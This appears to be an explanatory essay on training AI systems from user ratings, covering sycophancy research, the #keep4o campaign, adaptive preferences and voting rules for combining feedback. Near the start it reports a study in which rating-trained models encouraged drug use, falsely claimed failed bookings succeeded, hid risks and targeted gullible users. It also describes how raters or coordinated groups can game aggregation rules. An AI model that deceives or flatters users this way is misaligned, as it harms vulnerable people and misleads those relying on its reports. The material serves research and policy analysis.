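Months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a model directly on users' ratings. The researchers started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their tests. Another AI model played the users and rated the answers. In each round, the researchers gave a thumbs-up to the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and a thumbs-down to the worst-rated sixteenth, trained the model on those, and repeated the process with new conversations.

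In one set of conversations, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. In a second, they asked an assistant to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. In a third, they asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and in a fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their own views. Within a few rounds, harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings. The therapist encouraged heroin use, the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through, the adviser left out risks, and the model agreed with even the most extreme political opinions.

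Few real people would reward a therapist for this, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a group of users in which only 2% would. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or depended too much on the therapist, and that the rest were independent. The trained model encouraged the 2% to do harmful things and behaved properly with everyone else. In their online summary, the researchers add that the susceptible users fared almost as badly when they were a small share as when they were a large one, and suggest that the number of their conversations matters more than the percentage. A service with hundreds of millions of users would have many such conversations even if only 2% of its users were susceptible.

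Two remedies partly failed:

- Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data.
- Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training helped more. But the booking assistant stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips instead. The therapist still learned extreme behaviour by extrapolating from milder answers that users had rated highly.

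Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly missed the problem. Adding the safety data improved the model's scores on those tests but did not fix the therapist.

The experiments show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it would do so among real users. The researchers designed the users and conceded that the setup in which people asked about trying something harmful was unrealistic, but argued that their results matter as long as a small fraction of real people reward answers that harm them. The GPT-4o update and the Claude ratings make that easy to believe, although neither shows a model targeting vulnerable users.

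Later theory explains how a slight bias among raters can grow. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that, to a first approximation, training makes a model agree with users more often whenever agreeing answers have a higher average score than the others. The idealised training formula from earlier shows how large the effect can be. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. The two kinds of answer then get scores that differ by ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2. If the original model agreed with a mistaken belief in 20% of its answers, training with strength β = 5 gives:

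odds of agreeing = (0.2 / 0.8) × e^(5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.68

share of answers that agree = 0.68 / 1.68 ≈ 40%

A preference only slightly stronger than chance has doubled the rate of agreement with users. Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop the rate from rising. A company that used this penalty would still need to know when agreement is a mistake, since users are often right.

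### What three collections of human choices contain

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) made that distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They examined three datasets of people's choices between answers, used an AI model to rate each answer's agreement with the user from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit endorsement), and recorded whether the user's claim was valid. On a test set of 299 answers, the model's verdicts on whether the agreement was inappropriate matched those of most human judges about 92% of the time. The study's main measure is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

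| Source of the choices | More agreeable answer preferred | Tied | Less agreeable answer preferred | Gap | Gap for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The gaps are in percentage points. A tie was the most common result in all three collections, and people often preferred agreement where it was appropriate, such as when a user's factual claim was true. These results are evidence against the simple theory that people generally reward flattery and so teach it to models.

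The last column, which covers mistaken moral claims, including unfair judgements about other people, is less reassuring. Chatbot Arena's volunteers clearly preferred answers that backed the user up, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred answers that didn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the difference may come partly from the projects' different raters and tasks. Chatbot Arena's volunteers judge answers to their own questions, as people do when they use a thumbs button, so their result is probably the most relevant for a company that trains on user ratings.

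The researchers did not train a model on these choices, so they can't say how much sycophancy the choices would produce. Even a weak preference may be harmful. Chatbot Arena's volunteers preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, excluding ties, and in the worked example above, 55% was enough to double the rate of agreement. But the 59% includes many cases where the user was right.

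Dropping user ratings wouldn't solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI judge to train a small model to show qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, which they chose because these seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement. The model's rate of inappropriate agreement was about three points higher than when the judge favoured the opposite qualities. Putting a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points on average across 14 models. Sycophancy may even begin before a model learns from human feedback, though *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes conflicting evidence on this.

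### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some users keep defending a preference for months, even when the company tells them it is unhealthy. The #keep4o campaigners did so after their first protest, in August 2025, led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for subscribers. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days before its removal, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model partway through, regardless of which model the user had chosen.

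On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It added that newer models now had more personality and more settings for tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The petition with more than 20,000 signatures did not change its decision.

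The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people wanted GPT-4o. Free users couldn't choose it, so if OpenAI included them in the total, most of the people it counted had no way to show a preference for the model. Subscribers had to switch to it from a newer default.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, a paper from the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, examines the first protest more closely, using 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. Of the 31 posts with words such as "forced", 52% used the language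 of rights. These associations don't prove that losing the choice caused people to talk about rights, and the 381 accounts can't represent everyone who used GPT-4o.

One reading is that the protesters were a minority with a real interest. A creative professional wrote that losing the model without notice was a huge blow to their business. Some users also knew the model well. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, reports that members developed ways to detect small changes in a companion's personality between versions and tried to preserve that personality when the model changed. A random panel would probably not notice such changes or know why they mattered.

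On another reading, the product had fostered the attachment that people were defending. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally attuned to its users can lead them to oppose its retirement. OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

The British trial shows that a product can have this effect. On average over the month, people who talked to the warm versions felt about six points sadder when conversations ended than those who talked to the cold ones. By the end they were also about six points more interested in having an AI companion in future. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. Across all versions, 23% of participants became more attached to the model while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a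 warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. Yet warmth had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health, so attachment in itself was not a sign of harm.

Both readings could be true of the same person. A writer may have come to love GPT-4o because of how OpenAI trained it, and may also have lost a tool that improved their work.

### When the origin of a preference discredits it

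Philosophers call a preference adaptive when people have come to want only what their circumstances allow. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster asked why a society should be guided by what people want if they have adjusted their wants to what they can get. Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry region of India who apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to question it. Their earlier silence was not evidence that they had enough to eat.

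Still, every preference has a cause. People tend to love the food and music they grew up with, and this is no reason to ignore their tastes. So a reviewer needs a way to tell ordinary influence from the kind that makes a preference a bad guide.

Elster suggested checking whether a preference changes with the available options. Someone who prefers the city while living there, and the country after moving there, has merely adapted to each, while someone who has tried both and still prefers one has probably learned something. The #keep4o protesters do fairly well on this test, because many had used both models and wanted the older one. Elster also described the opposite mistake of wanting something because it is out of reach, and the anger about being "forced" to switch may be an example. But people who kept choosing GPT-4o for months after OpenAI restored it didn't want it only because it was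 unavailable.

A smoker who has tried giving up might pass Elster's test too. Under John Christman's account of autonomy, it also matters whether the person would have resisted the process that formed the preference if they had paid attention to it. Many smokers would say they would have resisted it. For GPT-4o, a reviewer could explain to users how training on quick ratings can favour flattery, and ask whether they still wanted the model. Some protesters had evidently heard such criticism and rejected it. One wrote that the connection between humans and AI was "not a bug" but a bond that mattered. A reviewer should take that answer seriously, although a person whose beliefs an assistant has distorted may defend them just as sincerely.

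There is good reason to discount a preference if the influence that produced it hid or distorted something the person would have wanted to know, or if the person rejects the preference after learning how it arose. A friendly manner that users can recognise for what it is meets neither condition. False praise for a business plan meets the first, because the user wanted to know whether the plan was any good.

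How much this matters depends on how the input is used. A rating that someone gave because an assistant had flattered them is weak evidence that the answer was good. In an announced vote, that person should still have one vote like everyone else, since elections don't exclude people who have believed advertisements. A subscriber's threat to leave is also real, regardless of how they became attached to the assistant.

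This reasoning is dangerous when a developer uses it. An assistant partly shapes the preferences of anyone who uses it every day, so the company can describe almost any unwelcome demand as a symptom of its own product. Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about adaptive preferences among poor women, warns against assuming that these women can't judge their own lives, and recommends involving them in deciding what would improve things. During the GPT-4o dispute, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon, in a post later deleted by roon. Users who read the post had some reason to doubt that the company would judge their attachment fairly.

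The best protection is to apply the same test to preferences the company likes. OpenAI defended retiring the old model by pointing out that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2. But the company had decided which models people saw first and who could choose the old one. If it discounts the protesters' attachment to the old model because the product encouraged that attachment, it should also discount the move to GPT-5.2, which its own decisions encouraged. A preference that fails the test loses weight as evidence, but that doesn't settle whether the company may overrule the people who hold it.

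### Checks a reviewer can make

Delayed ratings are the simplest check. The company asks users to rate randomly chosen conversations at the time and again after a week or a month. If users rate an answer much lower the second time, the company shouldn't train on the first set of ratings. Collecting delayed ratings is slow, so *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the outcome instead. An AI model predicts what would happen after a user followed the advice, such as whether something they bought met their needs, and a person or another AI model rates the advice with that outcome in mind. This is useful only if the prediction is realistic.

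Delayed ratings would probably catch the letter of resignation, but not a false belief that the user still holds, so someone also has to check the facts independently. The company should ask people for their opinion as well as count how often they return, because participants in the British trial could become more attached to a model that they enjoyed less.

A second check uses people who aren't used to the behaviour. The company could give a warm version to one random group and a plain version to another for a month, then ask everyone to choose between unlabelled answers from both. If each group prefers the version it has been using, familiarity explains part of the preference. If both prefer the warm one, the preference doesn't depend on which version they had used. A month is better than a day, since first impressions favour warmth. Newcomers aren't necessarily better judges, because people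 also learn what a model is good for by using it for a long time.

Averages can hide a small group that the model treats badly. Williams and colleagues advise developers to inspect suspicious answers from the training conversations, since general tests may never trigger the behaviour. A reviewer could start with users who say they can't cope without the assistant. If expert testers report unease, as OpenAI's did in April 2025, that is another reason to look closely before launch. The company should decide which checks to run, and how it will use the input, before it sees the ratings.

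In the invented case, few of the 1,000 panel members probably asked the assistant about implants, so its answers probably didn't produce their 62% support for the change. The 70% approval from ordinary raters is more doubtful. They had just read the balanced answer, and some may have liked it because it spared them a hard choice. The company could ask them again after they have talked to a surgeon and to deaf adults. It can't wait years to see how the children do, because a child's age affects how much an implant helps.

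If the company decides to recommend implants, it should first record what parents think of the balanced answer and, if it can do so ethically, keep giving that answer to a random group for a while. Once the recommendation is the default, many of the parents who rate it will already have followed it. Few people want to conclude that they chose wrongly for their child, so approval might be high whichever default the company picked.

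## Choosing how to count: responsiveness against resistance to steering

Even when the right people give honest ratings, the result depends on how the company combines them. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with 23 voters and three options. The voters could be users ranking three possible answers, A, B and C.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
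| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

- **Borda count:** an answer earns two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
- **Instant runoff:** the company drops C, which has the fewest first places, and gives its supporters' votes to their second choices. A beats B by 12 to 11.
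- **Ranked pairs:** the company compares the answers two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a circle, so it ignores the narrowest result, A's win over B. B comes first.

Nobody changed their mind, yet each answer won once. A company therefore needs reasons for its choice of rule, and two good reasons often conflict. It wants the model to respond when users' opinions really change, but it doesn't want a few determined people to move the result far from what everyone else wants. Ignoring all feedback would make the company impossible to steer, but it would also make the company useless to its users.

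### The Borda count inside reward learning

Under ideal conditions, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks the answers to a prompt by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another answer, drawn at random from the ones the company compares. Halpern and colleagues give three conditions under which the two rankings match exactly:

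- The company knows what share of people prefer each answer in every pair, as if it had unlimited comparisons.
- The reward model can give each answer any score, whatever scores it gives the others.
- The best-fitting scores are finite. This fails if, for example, one answer loses every comparison.

Once training has found the best-fitting reward scores, an answer's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual average, which is its Borda score. A higher reward score always means a higher predicted average, so ranking answers by reward score or by Borda score gives the same order. In practice, a company sees only some of the pairs, judged by some of the people, and the reward model estimates the rest, so the Borda count only approximates what training does.

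The Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that a smaller group loves. Critics complain that this rewards blandness. The count is also easy to manipulate.

Suppose 60 users rank A over B over C, and 40 rank B over A over C. With two points for a first place and one for a second, A wins by 160 to 140. The 40 can reverse this by falsely reporting that they rank B over C over A, which lowers A's total to 120, so B wins with 140.

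Raters who only see pairs can do the same thing by choosing C whenever it appears beside A. If every pair comes up equally often, a reward model trained on these choices would score B about 0.3 higher than A, although 60% of people still choose A over B. The other 60 users could retaliate by claiming to prefer C to B. A would then win again with 120 points, but C, which everybody likes least, would come second with 100.

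The company can also change the winner when everyone ranks the answers honestly. Suppose it adds a slightly worse copy of B to the comparison. The 60 rank the answers A, B, copy, C, and the 40 rank them B, copy, A, C. With three points for first, two for second and one for third, B now beats A by 240 to 220. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies are common in this kind of training, because language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer.

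Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training the reward model. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. The 40 users' lie would fail under this rule, since A still beats both B and C by 60 to 40. But a 51% majority counts for as much as a unanimous vote, so the reward model can't learn that people were divided.

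The same weakness affects public rankings of AI models. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues found in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) that strategic votes could raise a model by up to 20 places in a ranking built with the Bradley–Terry formula.

### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

Replacing the Borda count wouldn't remove the problem entirely. In the 1970s, Satterthwaite and the philosopher Allan Gibbard independently proved a theorem about rules that meet these conditions:

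- People submit rankings, and the rule picks a single winner without using chance.
- At least three options can win.
- People may rank the options in any order.

If such a rule is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting, it must be a dictatorship, in which one particular person's first choice among the possible winners always wins, whatever everyone else reports.

A company can escape the theorem by giving up one of its conditions. The easiest to drop is the requirement of at least three possible answers, because voters gain nothing by misreporting their preferences in a majority vote between two. But whoever picks the two answers has a lot of power over the result.

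A company can also use a random dictatorship, in which it draws one person at random for each decision and does what that person wants. People have no reason to misreport their wishes, because a person's report matters only if the company draws them, and then they get what they asked for. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary training on pooled comparisons can approximate a random dictatorship. The proof uses an idealised setting in which how much a person values an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's known features, raters always pick the answer they prefer, and the model faces the same mix of choices in use as in training. Under these assumptions, the model affects people, on average, as though it drew a rater at random for each choice.

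This is consistent with the Borda example, where the company always gives the winning answer. The 40 users there can safely praise C because they will never receive it. If the model instead chose answers at random, with odds based on raters' judgements, their lie would sometimes replace A, which they prefer, with C. The temptation to lie therefore probably returns when a company trains its model to give the highest-scoring answer nearly every time.

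Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in the worst case, random dictatorship achieves almost none of the benefit of the best model. This happens when a few people care intensely about something and most others mildly prefer the opposite. The loss was limited in the four sets of real judgements they examined, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI answers. Even so, a lottery is hard to defend for a medical default, because two parents with the same question could get different advice by chance.

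### What one dishonest rater can gain

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how a person who rates pairs of answers could steer the trained model by misreporting their preferences. In an adapted version of one of its examples, one rater values only detail and another values only warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on both, while answer B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth.

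| Value of each answer | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| To the first rater, honestly | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| To the second rater, honestly | 1/2 | 0 |
| Honest total | 1 | 3/4 |
| To the first rater, who pretends to dislike warmth | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total the company then sees | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both raters are honest, the company chooses A. The first rater can get B instead by pretending to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. The first rater then gains 1/4, the second loses 1/2, and the company believes it has picked the most popular answer.

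Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing training methods designed for raters who disagree are vulnerable to this kind of lie. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can destroy almost all of the benefit of one of these methods. These are mathematical results about research methods, so they don't show how easily one person could steer a commercial assistant.

They also show that preventing such lies can reduce welfare, meaning the average benefit to the raters. With k raters, any strategyproof method has a worst-case welfare ratio of at most 1/k, where the ratio compares the welfare the method achieves with that of the best possible model. With 100 raters, a strategyproof method might therefore achieve only 1% of the possible welfare.

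The proof relies on Gibbard and Satterthwaite's work, which shows that a strategyproof method has to either follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options. The first kind does terribly if the other 99 raters want the opposite, and the second does terribly if both options are nearly worthless. Ordinary feedback is rarely so extreme, so the result doesn't predict how well a method would do on it.

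The researchers then propose a method that avoids this limit by making extra assumptions. It works in three steps:

1. Estimate how much each rater values each feature of an answer, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' values, which is the middle one when they are lined up in order.
3. Choose the model that does best even if the true medians are as unfavourable as the margins of error allow.

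This method is approximately strategyproof. A rater may still gain a little by lying, because the estimates are imprecise, but the limit on that gain shrinks as each rater judges more pairs. Judging four times as many pairs roughly halves the limit.

The guarantee assumes that people's preferences are weighted sums of known features, that the comparisons cover the full range of what the model might do, and that the developer can adjust each feature independently. The last assumption fails in the example where more detail came with less warmth, and it probably fails for many features of real answers. The method also needs many judgements from each identified rater, and most people who tap a thumbs-down button give very few.

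### Groups that misreport together

Kleine Buening and colleagues consider one rater who changes their report while everyone else's stays the same. A company therefore can't use their guarantee to determine whether members of a forum could gain by coordinating, because a rule that is safe against every individual can still reward two people who coordinate.

Suppose three users decide by majority whether answers should include jokes and whether they should include links. Ana badly wants jokes and slightly prefers no links. Ben badly wants links and slightly prefers no jokes. Carla wants neither. If they vote honestly, both proposals lose by two votes to one. Ana can't improve on this alone, since voting for links would add links but not jokes. But if she and Ben agree to vote for each other's proposal, both pass, and each gets what they wanted most.

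A strategyproof rule removes the incentive to lie, so it also has no effect on a group whose members are sincere, such as 3,000 parents who really dislike an answer. The guarantee assumes that each rater is a different person, so it gives little protection to a company that mistakes one person's hundred accounts for a hundred raters.

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measure how probable a group of people with the same first choice can make that choice by misreporting their preferences. They want a limit on this probability, based on the group's share of the population. The Borda count has no such limit, and neither does idealised training that always gives the top-scoring answer. Random dictatorship has the strictest limit possible, because a group with 40% of the people gets its first choice 40% of the time. But a company can't run it on pairwise comparisons alone,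 since those don't show how many people put each answer first.

Kim and colleagues therefore use an approximation. They find each answer's lowest share of support in any head-to-head comparison, and have the model give the answers in proportion to those shares. In the earlier example with 60 and 40 users, A's lowest share is 60%, B's is 40% and C's is zero, so the model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. If the 40 users falsely rank C above A, the lowest shares stay the same, so they gain nothing by lying.

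In general the guarantee is weaker. A group with a share w of the population can't raise its favourite's chance above (1 + w)/2, which for a group of 10% is 55%. The researchers also tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. On average, a group could raise its favourite's chance by about 6 percentage points under the Borda-style method, and by less than 0.1 points under one version of their method. But resistance to steering can mean results that fewer people like. People preferred the Borda-style choice to a random film 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the version of the researchers' method that follows population shares most closely.

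Researchers have also tried training the aggregation rule itself, with a penalty whenever a simulated participant gains by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of such work, still lists resistance to strategic manipulation as an unsolved problem. An and Du explain that in auctions, where researchers have studied the approach most, a rule can look safe because the simulated participants lied poorly, and it may then fail against better liars.

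### Mean, median and capped influence

Some questions are answered on a scale, such as how formal the assistant should be, from 0 to 10. Suppose 90 users answer, with 30 each at 3, 4 and 5. Both the mean and the median are 4. If ten more people agree to answer 10, the mean rises to 4.6, while the median stays at 4. The group would need 30 votes to move the median at all, and more than 90 to bring it to 10.

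The median also removes the temptation to exaggerate that averaging creates. A person already above the median changes nothing by answering higher, and can only move the result away from what they want by answering lower. This assumes that people always prefer a result closer to their own ideal, so it doesn't work for a user who would like the assistant to be either very formal or very casual and hates anything in between.

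The median can ignore a large minority when opinion is divided. If 55 sincere users answer 3 and 45 answer 9, the median is 3, as if the 45 had not answered. The mean is 5.7, which gives them some influence but may please nobody. A divided public also makes the median easier to steer. If 11 more people answer 9, the median jumps from 3 to 9, while the mean only rises to about 6.0. A company should therefore look at the spread of answers before it relies on the median to resist steering.

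Another approach is to limit each person's influence, most simply by allowing one rating per person on each question. A trimmed mean removes a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers before averaging. In the example with ten coordinated votes at 10, removing the top and bottom tenth gives a mean of about 4.1 instead of 4.6. But trimming also removes sincere answers from people with unusual opinions, and it stops working well when the coordinated group is larger than the share the company trims.

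A cap on each person does little against a large group of real people, so a company might also cap the group's total weight. In the invented case, 270 of the 900 ordinary ratings, or 30%, are thumbs-down. If the forum's ratings together counted a tenth as much as all the ordinary ones, the thumbs-down share would rise to 36%. If the two groups counted equally, it would be 65%. The company can decide which side has the majority by choosing the cap, so it would need to set the cap in advance and explain it. It would still have to decide who belongs to the group.

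### Bridging and how people can fake it

A bridging rule doesn't reward a group for being large. It looks for options that people who usually disagree both support. The best-known example is Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users write notes on misleading posts and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. A rating is worth 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula that the system uses to predict each rating:

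predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average level of all ratings, and i_u measures how generous a rater is. The terms f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale that the system works out from past ratings and that usually matches political orientation. Their product is large when a rater and a note are on the same side. The remaining term, i_n, is the support for the note that shared political views can't explain. The system finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty on large values, and normally shows a note to the public only if i_n is above 0.40.

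Suppose 90 raters are at −1 on the scale and 10 are at +1, with μ at 0.2 and every rater equally generous. The next table leaves out the penalty.

| | Average rating from the 90 | Average rating from the ten | Plain average | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Second note | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

The second note passes, but the first fails despite its higher average because its support comes entirely from one side. Adding another thousand raters at −1 who rate the first note highly wouldn't help it.

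In Polis, the online consultation tool behind the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, people vote on short statements, and the software groups participants who vote alike. It then estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a statement and multiplies these estimates to get a score called group-aware consensus. If 95% of a group of 900 agree with a statement but only 20% of a group of 100 do, the score is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. A statement that 70% of each group supports scores 0.49 and ranks higher, although fewer people agree with it overall.

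Both methods make the model slower to respond to user input. In January 2025, only 7.9% of all Community Notes had the status "helpful", and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Bridging rules also can't settle a dispute in which every option divides people, though they may help indirectly by giving people a reason to write an option the other side could accept.

A group can try to beat a bridging rule by posing as two groups that disagree, since size alone isn't enough. Selvam and colleagues tested this on past Community Notes data and reported in July 2026 that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. They counted a note as lower-quality if it had at least ten ratings and scored below the median. That few ratings couldn't push any of the notes that scored low enough to count as "not helpful" over the threshold.

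The researchers ran simulations rather than manipulating live notes. They examined only the core formula, without X's other protections, and ignored the ratings a note attracts once it is public. So the 10.7% isn't an estimate of how many notes people have manipulated or could manipulate in practice. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X's parent company, which gave them detailed knowledge of the system and an interest in its reputation.

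As a safeguard, X now calculates a note's score twice, once from all ratings and once from only the ratings it asked contributors for. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't show the note as helpful. A group needs many more accounts to pass this check, because it can't choose which of them X will ask. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, the group would need about 100 times as many accounts.

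X also limits the influence of the most active 0.1% of raters by recalculating scores without them, and it requires a minimum number of helpful ratings from both sides. Each safeguard can also delay or block some good notes. The company publishes its code and rating data, which helped the researchers find the weakness and could help an attacker do the same.

### Three counts in the invented case

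The company that received the thumbs-down ratings about cochlear implants can count opposition to the balanced answer in three ways.

| What the company counts | Against the balanced answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings over the three days | 6,270 of 6,900 | 91% |
| Ordinary ratings, plus one per established campaign account | 3,270 of 3,900 | 84% |
| Panel members who want the change | 620 of 1,000 | 62% |

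The first two shares correspond to the 9% and 16% approval figures, and taking the median would lead to the same conclusion. Each rating is either a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, so the median is whichever has the majority. An extra 361 thumbs-down would have been enough to change it, and the campaign had thousands.

The company can copy X's safeguard by comparing the ratings people volunteered with the answers it asked for. Part of the gap between 84% and 62% comes from the difference in questions, because someone may dislike the balanced answer and still not want the assistant to recommend implants. But the gap is large enough that the company shouldn't train on the ratings automatically.

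If the company treats the panel's answers as a vote between two options, no member has a reason to lie, and the recommendation wins by 62% to 38%. If it adds a compromise as a third option, such as urging parents to see a specialist early without recommending surgery, supporters of the recommendation may be tempted to rank the compromise last.

A bridging rule could reverse the panel's result. Suppose the company treats deaf and hearing members as two groups and multiplies their levels of support, as Polis would. Of the 40 deaf members, 25% support the recommendation and 75% support the balanced answer. Of the 960 hearing members, about 64% support the recommendation and 36% support the balanced answer. The recommendation then scores about 0.16, and the balanced answer about 0.27.

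Neither score is high, and the result depends heavily on 40 people. It also depends on how the company chooses the groups. Polis groups people by how they vote on many statements, so it might not have separated deaf members from hearing ones. If the company grouped the panel by age or country instead, the recommendation might win again. The company should choose both the rule and the groups before it looks at the panel's answers, and publish why it thinks this question needs more than a majority.

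## Protecting the outvoted

The usual way of training a model gives the 38% of the panel who oppose the change less protection than a bridging rule would, because it can turn a modest majority among raters into answers that almost always reflect the majority view.

### How training magnifies a majority

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The best-fitting reward scores then differ by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. In the idealised training formula of Halpern and colleagues, where β is the strength of the training, the ratio of A's probability to B's becomes:

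P(A) / P(B) = original ratio × e^(β × 0.405) = original ratio × 1.5^β

| Strength β | Share of A if the model first gave it half the time | Share of A if the model first gave it a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 5 | 88% | 65% |
| 10 | 98% | 94% |

If the model starts out giving each answer equally often, then at a strength of 1 its answers match the raters' opinions. At a strength of 10, the model almost never gives the answer that 40% of people prefer, even if it originally gave that answer 80% of the time. Researchers call this narrowing "preference collapse."

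Weaker training would keep more of the mix of opinions, but also more mistakes. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, and 10% of raters carelessly prefer the one with a factual error. Trained at a strength of 1, the model would give that answer 10% of the time. A developer therefore has good reason to train hard, but because one score covers both errors and differences of opinion, doing so also makes minority views rarer in the model's answers.

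In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) observed what happened to minority opinions under direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model. As training continued, two small models favoured the majority's answers by a growing margin, while the margins for the least common opinions were negative and kept falling. This is partly arithmetic, because with only two answers, favouring one means disfavouring the other.

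Developers can lose minority opinions even earlier, by replacing several people's ratings with a majority vote before training begins. Ali and colleagues found that raters disagreed on 85.3% of the answers in their study of gender-related prompts. Models trained on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than models trained on majority votes. Some of the gain may have come from more training examples, and a less toxic model doesn't necessarily serve minorities better. Still, the result suggests the dissenting ratings contained useful information.

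Giving nearly every user what the majority prefers is sometimes harmless. If 60% of users want a summary at the top of long answers, a consistent default is probably better than one that changes at random. The outvoted have a stronger complaint when they lose something important, or when the same people lose every time.

### Losing every time

Suppose a company holds ten votes on unrelated defaults, and each ends 60 to 40. If each majority is a fresh mix of people, a typical user wins six of the ten, and only about one user in 10,000 loses them all. If the same people form the majority each time, the other 40% lose all ten, even though everyone had an equal vote in both cases.

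The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that when one group loses on nearly everything, a democracy fails to treat its members as equals, which weakens its authority over them. He calls such groups persistent minorities. Lani Guinier, an American legal scholar, gave a small example in *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994). Students at a Chicago high school voted on the songs for their prom, and the Black students, who were a minority, held a separate prom because their favourites kept losing.

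One of Guinier's remedies was cumulative voting, which lets people put several votes on whatever matters most to them. Suppose 100 users each have ten votes to decide ten defaults. If 80 of them put one vote on each default and the other 20 put all ten votes on the same one, the 20 win that default by 200 votes to 80. This lets a minority win sometimes without controlling everything. But the rule also helps 20 people who most want the model to insult someone else.

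American constitutional law has tried to identify which minorities need special protection. In a footnote to *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the Supreme Court suggested that judges might look harder at laws affecting "discrete and insular minorities", since ordinary politics may fail to protect them. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman objected in *Beyond Carolene Products* (1985) that such groups often find it easier to organise, and that people who are scattered and hard to identify may be worse off.

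Ackerman's objection applies well to a shared model. Deaf signers have a common language, schools and associations, so they can campaign. People with a rare illness may never have met one another. A bad answer about their condition may bring only a few unexplained thumbs-down ratings a year, so a company that protects only the minorities it hears from will miss them.

### Limits grounded in rights

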